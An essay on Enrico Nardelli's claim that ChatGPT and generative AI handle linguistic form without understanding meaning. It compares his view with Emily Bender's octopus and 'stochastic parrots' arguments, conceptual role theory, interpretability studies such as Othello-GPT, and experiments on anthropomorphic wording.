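# Enrico Nardelli's argument that ChatGPT and generative AI lack understanding

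## Nardelli's argument as he stated it in 2023 and 2024

Enrico Nardelli, an Italian computer scientist, argues that ChatGPT and similar programs handle the form of language without grasping what it means. He has argued this since March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, mostly in short articles for the Italian online newspaper StartMAG, which he republishes in Italian and English on the blog Link&Think. He writes about generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request. His argument is basically philosophical, but he writes for parents, teachers and legislators, and his articles usually end with advice about who should use these systems and under what rules.

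Nardelli is a full professor of informatics, the usual European word for computer science, at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, where he has worked in the mathematics department since 2002. His *Curriculum Vitae of Enrico Nardelli* (2024) lists more than 150 papers on algorithms, databases, information systems and, more recently, the teaching of informatics. From 2018 to 2023 he was president of Informatics Europe, the association of European informatics departments and research laboratories. He founded and directs the laboratory on informatics in schools of CINI, the Italian inter-university consortium for informatics. He also coordinates Programma il Futuro, a joint project with the education ministry that has introduced about three million pupils to the principles of informatics, according to his home page, *Enrico Nardelli*. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, he published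 *La rivoluzione informatica* ("The informatics revolution"), a book for general readers and policy-makers. In it he introduced the term "cognitive machine" for any computing system, because all such systems automate logical operations that only people used to perform.

### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software splits the training text into tokens and gives each one a number. The network is a long formula with billions of adjustable values. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

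Suppose the sequence is "The capital of Italy is" and the original text continues with "Rome". If the network gave "Rome" a probability of 0.6, the training program records an error of −ln 0.6, about 0.51. If the probability had been 0.9, the error would have been about 0.11. The program then slightly changes the adjustable values to lower the error, and repeats this process for an enormous number of predictions. A mechanism called attention lets the network represent each token as a weighted mix of the tokens around it, so that "bank" after "river" gets different values from "bank" after "savings".

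A network with only this training can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Companies therefore train it further on sample dialogues and on people's ratings of its answers. When a user types a question, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. This basic loop does not include a step that checks the text against the world, which is one reason a model can produce a hallucination, a plausible but false statement.

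Nardelli (2023) writes in *Our children are not guinea pigs* that ChatGPT rests on a probabilistic model of language containing statistics on the most plausible continuations of sequences of words. This describes the output fairly, but a reader could imagine a table of stored phrases. Guido Vetere criticized that picture in an exchange with Nardelli (2023) on an Italian mailing list, complaining that some participants insisted on treating LLMs as slightly odd databases. His counter-example was a novel, *Il collezionista di venti*, which GPT had credited to him and which he could not find even on Amazon. The model had not copied that from anywhere. We cannot determine from the training procedure alone what a network must build internally to predict well.

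### Syntax, semantics and projection

Nardelli first put the argument in a few lines on 17 March 2023, on the mailing list of the Nexa Center for Internet and Society in Turin. He repeated it almost word for word in StartMAG on 3 April; the English version is Nardelli, in *The debate on the future in society of Artificial Intelligence has just begun*. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Chatbots show a competence like that of people at the level of syntax, the arrangement of words into well-formed text.
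2. They are "light years away" from people's semantic competence, and have no real understanding of the meaning of what they produce.
3. Their output nevertheless has a form that is meaningful to people.
4. Therefore people project onto the output a meaning that is in themselves.

He calls this the main threat that chatbots pose to humans.

In the April article, Nardelli asserts all three premises. The first and third need little defence, since anyone who had used ChatGPT could see that it wrote fluent and readable prose. The move from them to the conclusion needs a claim about psychology, which he had argued for two weeks earlier in the article on children. There he quotes the psychiatrist Irvin Yalom, who wrote that "We are meaning-seeking creatures" and that the brain automatically sorts incoming stimuli into configurations. Nardelli's slogan follows from this idea and is modelled on the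 one about beauty: "intelligence is in the brain of the reader". On the Nexa list, Maurizio Lana (2023) described the mechanism in *semantizzazione/significazione*. People attach sense to single things, as when a rose becomes a message of love, and to sequences of things, as when a run of words becomes a great poem by Leopardi. Lana added that people cannot stop doing this, and that they do it to dawns and storms too.

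Later literature also describes the psychological habit Nardelli describes, and has names for it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term *linguistic pareidolia* for the impression of a mind behind coherent or emotionally expressive language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. It also describes the ELIZA effect, in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify.

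But projection cannot show that the machine lacks understanding. Readers also supply meaning when the author is a person. Someone reading a letter in a familiar language interprets a great deal, and the writer may still have meant every word. Projection is an error only if there was no understanding behind the text. The whole argument therefore depends on premise 2, for which the April article offers no support.

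Nardelli gives limited support for this in what he wrote on the Nexa list. In his message of 17 March, he presents ChatGPT as a real-world version of the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. Nardelli does not discuss the well-known reply that the man is only a component and that understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system of man, book and room.

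Giovanni Biscuolo, another member of the list, replied with a different objection, asking whether anyone was claiming that ChatGPT was general, "aka strong", artificial intelligence. But the two terms differ. A general system has a wide range of abilities, while strong AI in Searle's sense is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Nardelli needs to deny only the strong AI thesis, and he is worried about ordinary users, who may believe something like it without ever stating it.

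### The exchange on Chomsky

He had tried an empirical argument three days before. The linguist Noam Chomsky had published an article on ChatGPT in the *New York Times* on 8 March, and Nardelli defended it on the list in the thread *A proposito dell'articolo di Chomsky sul NYT* (2023). He argued in part that a child masters language from far fewer examples than ChatGPT's makers used, he guesses by some orders of magnitude, much as people learn chess from far fewer games than AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered board games. He added that people also know the meaning of what they do and know that they know it. The difference in data is real, and it is relevant to Chomsky's point that ChatGPT will teach linguists little about how humans acquire language. It is less relevant to premise 2. AlphaZero plays chess very well even though it didn't learn as humans do, so an unusual way of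 learning does not prove that the result lacks something.

Nardelli also supported his argument with a test on 14 March 2023, when he asked the 13 February release of ChatGPT to analyse the clauses of a paragraph from his own message. The paragraph has two sentences, but ChatGPT counted one. It also labelled a main clause as subordinate, then gave a correct definition of a main clause. Nardelli concluded that the system had seen many descriptions of grammar rules but had "not been able to get any understanding of them", and that a secondary-school pupil would do better with far less training.

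This is weak evidence because it comes from one prompt given to one early release. It is also in some tension with premise 1, that chatbots match people in syntax, because the failure was in analyzing syntax. Producing grammatical sentences and parsing them are different skills, so the two don't contradict each other, but some tension remains.

Roberto Dolci replied in the thread the next day with contrary evidence. Dolci (2023) said that ChatGPT had reached the level of a nine-year-old on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, after scoring like a three-year-old the previous November. Nardelli answered that he was no cognitive scientist and that his view might be extremely naive, but that he found the comparison very misleading. He wrote that the minds he knows have semantics, while ChatGPT has only syntactic abilities and uses statistics to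 approximate semantic ones. Dolci accepted that the test was itself an approximation but refused to dismiss the result for that reason. He considered the jump from age three to age nine in a few months a measure of the models' growing capacity for inference.

In these two replies, Nardelli counts a failed grammar exercise as evidence against understanding but does not count a passed theory-of-mind test as evidence for it. He made this explicit in the April exchange with Vetere, where he granted that the competence of these systems appears to overlap with people's in some cases, such as passing tests, but denied that such competence is a sign of understanding in the human sense. The asymmetry can be defended, since a teacher learns something when a pupil recites a rule and then misapplies it, whereas a correct answer might come from memory. But if no test result could change Nardelli's position,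 the grammar exercise does not support it either, and the position really rests on Searle's principle about form and meaning. Most of the mistakes he reported in 2023 could disappear from later models without weakening that principle, so their presence in 2023 was never much of an argument for it.

The word "approximates" in the exchange suggests a difference of degree, since an approximation can be poor or close and can improve. Nardelli writes as though the difference were one of kind, so that better statistics would only make a better imitation, but the only reason he gives is the thought experiment.

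### What he wanted done

Nardelli drew practical conclusions at the same time as he set out the theory. His article on children, which StartMAG published on 19 March 2023, starts from a conversation that Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, had posted on Twitter. A user posing as a 13-year-old girl described a planned trip with someone 18 years older whom she had met online, and the chatbot, which Nardelli identifies as ChatGPT, replied with encouragement. Nardelli agreed with Harris that children must not be the subjects of laboratory experiments, but his concern went beyond dangerous answers. He argued that a child who hands over reading, writing and summarising loses the exercise through which the mind grows, just as nobody gives toddlers electric cars to spare them the effort of learning to walk. He was far less worried about universities and workplaces, where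 he compared the benefits to those of machine translation.

The article of 3 April opens with a thought experiment. A salesman offers a nuclear reactor the size of a flat's gas boiler, which will supply hot water for ten years for a few thousand euros. Occasionally one overheats and causes a small nuclear explosion. Society would survive that, but nobody would allow the device to be sold freely, even if the makers promised a fix soon or warned that other countries would build it anyway. Nardelli holds that generative AI has comparable power at the cognitive level and spreads more easily, because a company can copy software instantly but must ship boilers one at a time. The analogy works well against those two excuses, which AI companies do use. But it depends on the most disputed point, that the harm from a chatbot is grave enough to resemble an explosion.

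Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had just imposed a provisional limit on OpenAI's processing of Italians' personal data (Razzante, 2023, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*), and ChatGPT went offline in the country. The grounds included unlawful collection of personal data (Razzante, *Il Garante, l'IA deve darsi dei limiti per non minacciare i diritti*). Nardelli called the decision appropriate "even though not decisive". On the Nexa list, Nardelli (2023) left its legality to the jurists and defended it as socially desirable, arguing that one does not leave a Ferrari in the hands of a 14-year-old. He did not mind that the decision rested on a privacy rule, and pointed out that Al Capone was convicted of tax evasion.

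Nardelli did not want research to stop. He understood why colleagues had signed the open letter of 29 March, which asked for a six-month pause in developing the next generation of chatbots, but he sided with critics, including Emily Bender, who thought it distracted from present harms. He preferred a complaint by the Center for AI and Digital Policy to the US Federal Trade Commission about deceptive behaviour towards consumers, and an open letter from Leuven University in Belgium. The Leuven letter warned of manipulation, because some users form a bond with what they perceive as another human being. It proposed public awareness campaigns, research on fundamental rights, a broad debate and a legal framework with strong guarantees, with existing law protecting citizens in the meantime. By mid-April Nardelli went further and said it was not right to keep such systems open to the public while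 their makers worked on corrections.

Of these concerns, only the one about manipulation and deception draws directly on the projection in premise 2. The Garante's case was about personal data, and the reactor's danger does not depend on its lack of understanding. Nardelli made a similar distinction when he described the question of understanding as technical and the questions of social cost and public access as political.

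The same holds for his article on schools of 4 January 2024. By then Nardelli (2024), in *The ChatGPT storm and education*, conceded that generative AI produces work "often indistinguishable from what a person would make". He repeated the point about projection and went on to give five objections to pupils' use of the tools:

- Only someone who already knows a subject can spot the errors.
- Large companies control the tools without outside oversight.
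- Users of an unfinished product work for its maker for free.
- Pupils who do not practise summarising and arguing will never learn to do so.
- Nobody had sought ethical approval for what amounted to an experiment on minors, although he and his colleagues had needed it to compare two ways of teaching one programming concept.

He said explicitly that the fourth would hold even if the answers were always correct. As a remedy, he proposed less homework, more oral work and smaller classes, with room for a teacher to demonstrate and discuss the tools.

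### "Mechanical intelligence"

Nardelli had earlier borrowed a substitute name for the technology, SALAMI (Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences), which Stefano Quintarelli had coined to stop people from crediting the systems with too much. He argued more fully about the name in two StartMAG articles of 18 and 25 February 2024, the second of which is in English as *Artificial or mechanical, that's the question* (Nardelli, 2024).

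Nardelli begins with the 1955 research proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence". The proposal described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The machine only has to behave as if it were intelligent, and Nardelli thinks people have since forgotten this qualification. When someone calls a dog intelligent, everyone can see that it is a dog and understands the word as a metaphor. People can't see a chatbot's physical nature, and they are used to dealing with one another through screens, so nothing reminds them that the word is a metaphor there too.

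Nardelli argues that the grammar of the phrase "artificial intelligence" also misleads. In "artificial heart", the adjective describes the material and the noun gives the function: the object pumps blood as a heart does but is not made of flesh. "Artificial intelligence" therefore implies that the function is truly intelligence and only the material is different. "Mechanical", by contrast, describes a way of operating. He says that calling a computer system an artificial intelligence is like calling a submarine an artificial fish, adapting a saying attributed to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, and that "mechanical fish" would be more accurate. He therefore proposes "mechanical intelligence", which is close to the "machine intelligence" of Alan Turing's day. In his view, the phrase should remind people that the system works only through logic and reason, without the bodily dimension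 through which humans know the physical world, the emotional dimension on which their relationships rest, or the artistic dimension. He hopes it would also make people warier of handing public decisions to machines, because he believes the common good can emerge only from democratic debate.

Nardelli's reasoning about the heart is neat, but his remedy doesn't fit it well. He writes that "The problem lies in the word 'intelligence'", yet he keeps that word and replaces "artificial". A mechanical heart is still a heart, so the new adjective still implies that the machine has intelligence. In March 2023 he had been stricter, saying that intelligence was only the embodied intelligence of people and that using the term for machines was misleading. His earlier term, "cognitive machine", would have been a better choice because it avoids the noun, although "cognitive" has some of the same problems.

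The case for a new name also differs from the article of 3 April 2023, which concerned meaning, because it rests on the lack of a body, feelings and aesthetic sense. Nardelli had already tied having a body to intelligence in March 2023. A system without a body, feelings or aesthetic sense could still grasp what "seven is a prime number" means, unless meaning depends on having a body, which Nardelli suggests but does not argue for. And "purely logical-rational" describes a spreadsheet or a chess program much better than a language model, whose output he had himself traced to statistics.

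### Would another name change what users believe?

Nardelli offers no evidence that it would, and admits that a term used for 70 years will be hard to replace. Others have shared the hope. Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced in 2022 that she would stop using the words "artificial intelligence". *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) proposes "probabilistic automation" instead. Researchers have now run enough experiments on wording to give some idea of the answer.

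*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), an older study, comes closest to testing a change of label alone. It compared how people judged decision-making software under different names. When the software evaluated employees' work, calling it an "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence" raised ratings of fairness by about 0.7 points and of trust by about 0.6. When it assigned work, the gain in trust disappeared. Calling it an "automated system" made no significant difference. A name can matter, then, but the effect depended on the task, and here the less human term made people trust the software more, which counts against the hope that a colder name will make them cautious.

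Changing how AI is described, and not just what it is called, has had little effect on people's views of it. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* asked 954 people which of two fictitious systems they would trust. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, summarize it as one of two earlier studies that found no overall effect of wording on judgments of AI products. Hou and her co-authors then ran their own test between January and May 2026, covering a broader set of views about AI. They edited published articles on language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, one with anthropomorphic language, which attributes human traits to the system, and one without. Where one version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. American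 participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages, and 815 responses passed a comprehension check.

The wording did not substantially change whom people held responsible for harm, whether they feared losing control to AI, or what they expected for jobs. A separate group did change its views after reading articles on catastrophic risk, so the questions could detect a change. Hou and colleagues do not rule out effects that build up over years of exposure, which is the kind Nardelli has in mind. They asked for opinions on AI policy and risk, but did not ask directly whether a chatbot understands.

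In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video explained how LLMs generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as potential companions. Participants then rated how far LLMs possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Compared with no video, the companion video raised the ratings, while the other two did not change them. A second study with 604 people, nine months later, found the same pattern.

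This is close to a direct test of "mechanical intelligence", and the conditions favored the idea, since participants got several minutes of explanation where Nardelli proposes a single adjective. They attributed no less mind to the models afterwards. The second study did find that people who had seen the machine video relied less on answers that contradicted themselves, an effect Nardelli could welcome. On this evidence, describing the models as machines may make users a little more careful without changing what they think the models are. The companion result supports restraining companies that sell chatbots as friends, which is a different policy from renaming.

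One could have predicted the weak effect of names from Nardelli's own theory of projection. If fluent text prompts readers to look for a mind, as premise 3 and his psychological account both imply, then every reply does so, whatever the product is called. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise attributes much of the risk to fluent dialogue, personalisation that resembles memory, and socially responsive language. Makers can tone those features down, for instance by removing a chatbot's first-person talk about itself. That would change the form of the output, which Nardelli had identified in 2023 as the source of the problem.

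## Comparison with Emily Bender, and whether text alone can teach meaning

In 2023 Nardelli offered only an undeveloped thought experiment to support his second premise, that chatbots do not really understand what they write. The American linguist Emily Bender had defended much the same premise three years earlier in a form that is easier to test, with definitions and an argument about what a system can learn from its training data.

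### The octopus

Bender, who teaches at the University of Washington, wrote "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. NLU stands for natural language understanding. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, researchers repeatedly claimed that such models understood text. Bender (2024) recalled in a talk that "interminable Twitter arguments" preceded the paper.

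Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to convey or achieve, and it concerns something outside language. *Meaning* is the relation between the two, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent it can convey. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the window closed, and a listener who closes it has recovered that intent. A language model's training text contains expressions but not intents, and Bender and Koller argue that a learner who sees only the expressions cannot work out which intents they convey.

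The octopus thought experiment illustrates this. Two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks B to try it, the octopus can praise the idea as B used to without knowing what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and A will find the reply meaningful. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no useful answer.

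In Searle's room the answers are always perfect, so no behaviour could count against his conclusion. Bender and Koller's octopus is found out, so their argument predicts that a learner of form alone will fail at new tasks that depend on the world. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls a much smaller example, their claim that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". That claim proved wrong within the year, when OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples.

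The bear example applies less clearly to chatbots, because they are trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks, while the octopus had overheard nothing about them. The argument also covers fewer systems than it once did. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning if its text came with other data that represented the speakers' intents. Many current models train on images as well as text, and on the results of running the code they write.

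### "Stochastic parrots" and Bender's present position

The claim became famous through a second paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper is mostly about other problems, including training data that over-represents dominant groups and datasets too large for anyone to document. But it also describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

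"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper Bender co-wrote, gives two reasons for denying that language models understand language. The first is the argument she and Alexander Koller made in 2020, using the example of an octopus, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. The second is that models that scored well on tests of understanding did badly once researchers removed superficial cues from the questions. The paper adds that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. This claim goes further than the octopus argument because it concerns what is inside the network as well as what the training data lack.

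Bender is now more hostile to the technology than her argument about meaning would require. In 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which the radio programme Techtonic presented as a way to see through AI hype and push back on it (*Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"*, 2025). The book is also out in Italian, and librobreve recommends it as an antidote to triumphal rhetoric (*L'inganno dell'intelligenza artificiale di Emily M. Bender e Alex Hanna (Fazi)*). In her February 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender asked humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and scholarship. In August Bender (2026) announced a newsletter article on leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance. In the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), a November episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater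 3000, her podcast with Hanna, people who work on "AI safety" are called grifters.

At least one of her arguments for this position is poor. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told an audience in November 2024 that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 ball. But a model's answer, unlike a Magic 8 ball's, depends closely on the question and is right far more often than a random one. She may have meant that training rewards likely text and produces truth only as a by-product. That is a fair description of the first stage of training, but correct output can be a by-product and still be reliable.

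### Where Nardelli cites her, and where they only agree

*The debate on the future in society of Artificial Intelligence* (3 April 2023) cites Bender only on the pause letter. Nardelli writes that she, "among others", noted that the letter raised false problems, such as an imminent "digital mind", and neglected real ones. The real problems he lists include secrecy about how companies build and test the systems, misinformation, and the use of natural resources.

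This is close to what she and her co-authors had published three days earlier. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces the harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and asks regulators for transparency, accountability and protection against exploitative labour. Nardelli also raises labour, but cites the sociologist Antonio Casilli on it.

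Nardelli did not adopt Bender's low opinion of the technology. In the same article, he compares the power of generative AI to nuclear power, which is hard to reconcile with a statement against exaggerated claims about what these systems can do.

Nardelli's view of meaning is similar to Bender's, but he does not cite her for it in that article. Her view was available to Italian readers at the time. In *Media*, Bender lists an interview in *La Repubblica* on 26 March 2023 in which she called ChatGPT just a parrot. But Nardelli had posted his formulation on the Nexa list nine days earlier, citing Searle.

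They also explain the lack of meaning differently. Bender and Koller attribute it to what the training data lacks, while Nardelli, at least from 2024, attributes it to the kind of thing the machine is, calling its intelligence "disembodied". A model that learns from video as well as text would partly meet Bender and Koller's condition but would still not meet Nardelli's.

Nardelli and Bender both say that readers supply the meaning. Nardelli's line that intelligence is "in the brain of the reader" resembles a heading in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder", though he credits only the old saying about beauty. Bender and her co-authors explain better than he does why readers do this. People understand one another by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do the same with writers they have never met. Fluent text therefore prompts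 this guessing even when nobody wrote it, which explains why a chatbot is more convincing than a cloud shaped like a face.

A reader who finds meaning that no author intended may still be right. *Mapping latent spaces*, an essay on using language models for historical research, points out that historians regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and political trends, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. Under Bender and Koller's definition, such patterns have no meaning, which suggests that the definition fits conversation better than other kinds of meaning.

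Nardelli and Bender also object to the term "artificial intelligence", and both refer to the 1955 proposal. Nardelli is amused by its claim that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, but he attributes this to the usual exaggeration of funding requests. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says the phrase was a marketing term from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She lists protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots as separate, purpose-built systems. That is true of protein folding, but a single language model now translates, writes code and answers questions about chess.

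Emily Bender's advice on wording would rule out Nardelli's term "mechanical intelligence". In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing what people use a system to do and avoiding flattering metaphors about cognition. They admit that the resulting wording can be clunky.

Bender and Nardelli disagree most about usefulness. In a lecture at a Toronto children's hospital, Bender (2023) said there were "almost no appropriate use cases" for language models. Nardelli calls machine intelligence a "powerful amplifier" of logical reasoning and says that cognitive machines are to the brain what the car is to the legs. He therefore wants rules and child protection, while Bender increasingly wants people to refuse to use the systems. Both believe the systems understand nothing, so that premise cannot settle whether anyone should use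 them.

### Can relations between words be enough?

The most direct reply to Bender and Koller came from the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the DeepMind researcher Felix Hill in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They say the octopus argument assumes what it needs to prove, that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. Nobody can point at what "justice" refers to, and a "perpetual motion machine" could not exist, yet both terms are meaningful.

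Their example of a concrete word is "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of glass, exist only online, or, among intelligent ants, be a chemical signal. People would recognize each as a stamp because one pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, here payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, most people who use *f = ma* cannot say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another.

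Text could teach relations of this kind because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite evidence that models learn such relations. A model trained only on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour, and language models given a few examples that tied words to real things could match the rest. If so, the octopus lacks fairly little in such a domain, since encountering a few real objects, such as coconuts, might be enough to connect much of what it already knows to the world.

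Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They accept that the octopus lacks other parts, such as knowing what a coconut looks like, and think that perception and agency may be needed for the most human-like understanding. Bender and Koller are therefore right about the coconut but, if conceptual role theory is correct, wrong to conclude that the octopus grasps no meaning at all. One difficulty for the theory is that a web of relations might fit more than one subject, in which case something outside the web has to settle which one it is about.

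*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another reply, by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the name's reference in the same way. A critic could answer that a person who picks up a name intends to use it as others do, and that whether a model has such an intention is the point in dispute. The survey also cites a 2022 poll in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

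### The objection from word embeddings

The same dispute came up on the Nexa mailing list in October 2023, in the thread *IA, lavoro, immaginari*. Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at Pisa, called the parrot description superficial because it left out word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a model, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Attardi said embeddings were a way to assign meaning to words, which philosophy and linguistics had failed to find in two thousand years.

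Giacomo Tesio, a programmer, replied with a three-sentence corpus: "Giuseppe writes", "Giuseppe reads" and "Giuseppe reads or writes". Counting which words appear together gives "reads" and "writes" the same numbers, [1, 0, 0, 0.5], although they mean different things. For Tesio, the meaning of "read" is the experience of reading. Two friends who go for a coffee and agree to call this "fefare" have given the word a meaning without any statistics. Tesio's view is closer to Nardelli's than to Bender's.

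Attardi answered that the network learns embeddings while learning to predict words, rather than by counting, and that attention then adjusts them to each sentence. Tesio's corpus is also far too small to show much, since "Giuseppe" and "or" come out identical in it too. But a better way of calculating similarity of use does not turn it into meaning. Bender holds that similarity of use gives a clue to similarity of meaning, along with a good deal of information about people's biases, but is "nothing like understanding".

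Tesio then demanded that Attardi say which shade of meaning each number stood for. This was too strict, because a network can spread one piece of information over many numbers. Attardi pointed to research that had recovered the whole grammatical structure of a sentence from BERT's internal values. Giovanni Biscuolo countered with a review of research on BERT, which found that the model had learned that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Later models answer such questions easily, but Biscuolo also quoted a caution from the review that has held up better: "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used".

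### Looking inside the network

Kenneth Li and colleagues addressed that caution directly in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games of Othello, a board game. Each game was only a list of the squares on which the players had placed discs, and the network never saw a board or the rules. After training, only about 0.01 percent of its predictions were illegal moves. Memorization cannot explain this, because the network did almost as well on games with an opening that they had removed from the training data.

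Li and colleagues then trained a second, simple program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal values. The probe was wrong for 1.7 percent of squares, against about 26 percent when it read an untrained network. Next they changed the internal values so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, and checked which moves the network predicted. In 1,000 test positions, its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the change. The network's predictions therefore depended on the board state it had computed.

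Othello-GPT therefore had a simple world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, from which a system can draw conclusions. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed, because the network recorded squares as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

Other follow-ups were less favourable. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan could predict very well with a poor map of the city. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their answers included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of streets, accuracy fell to 67 percent in one test.

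Othello-GPT shows that learning to predict form alone can produce a model of what lies behind the form, so a description of how training works isn't enough to rule out such a model. The claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that language models have no model of the world was too general. But Othello is an easy case because the list of moves fixes the position completely, whereas text about the world is incomplete and often false. The experiment also doesn't connect the network's representation of the squares to a physical board, so Bender and Koller's point about reference stands.

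In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied one of the company's full-sized language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to a recognizable idea, and traced which features led to a given answer. They then tested the explanation by altering the corresponding values in the real model.

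When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The answer depended on a relation between concepts, as Piantadosi and Hill describe, and a store of ready-made phrases would not change its answer in this way.

To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the answer along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two. But when asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. So a model's ability to do something can differ from its ability to explain it, as happened in Nardelli's 2023 grammar test.

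The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude is also not a clean test of learning from text alone, because Anthropic had trained it further as an assistant. Still, the study makes it hard to maintain that such a model handles only the surface of language. Whether organized and usable relations between concepts amount to understanding depends on how understanding is defined. Piantadosi and Hill would say they do, at least in part, while Bender and Koller would still ask for a link to speakers' intents and to things in the world. Nardelli requires a body and feelings, so no study of a network's internal values could satisfy him.

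## Nardelli's criticism of hype about business, software and learning, 2025 and 2026

From April 2025, most of what Nardelli published about generative AI was about measurable results: how many companies earned money from it, how often it was wrong, and how much of a programmer's job it could do. This shift began on 19 April, when Nardelli (2025) wrote in the StartMAG article *All the chickens (of AI’s) are coming home to roost* that a system can be competent with words without being competent about the world they describe.

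In 2023 Nardelli had written about understanding and meaning. Competence is a looser idea that can mean grasping how things are, but people more often use it for getting things right. A customer can judge a plumber's competence by whether the pipe stops leaking. Nardelli moves from one sense to the other without comment. He argues that because readers supply the understanding these systems lack, "we could never truly rely on them to replace people". Later results can count for or against this prediction.

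His evidence in April was thin. Andriy Burkov, who writes books on machine learning, had said that a model's mathematical reasoning helps only people who can already recognise a wrong answer. The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong had written that anyone reminded of a brain by a language model is projecting. Nardelli was pleased that both were repeating what he had said two years earlier, but their agreement adds no evidence. Burkov was also reacting to poor results in a field where AI has since proved famous theorems. Nardelli also cited a survey in which 76% of experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that LLMs would lead to artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities, but a less general system could still do a good deal of office work.

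Nardelli also expected the investment bubble to start deflating in 2025, but it kept growing. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) expects data center construction to rank among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, though he calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

### Companies without a return

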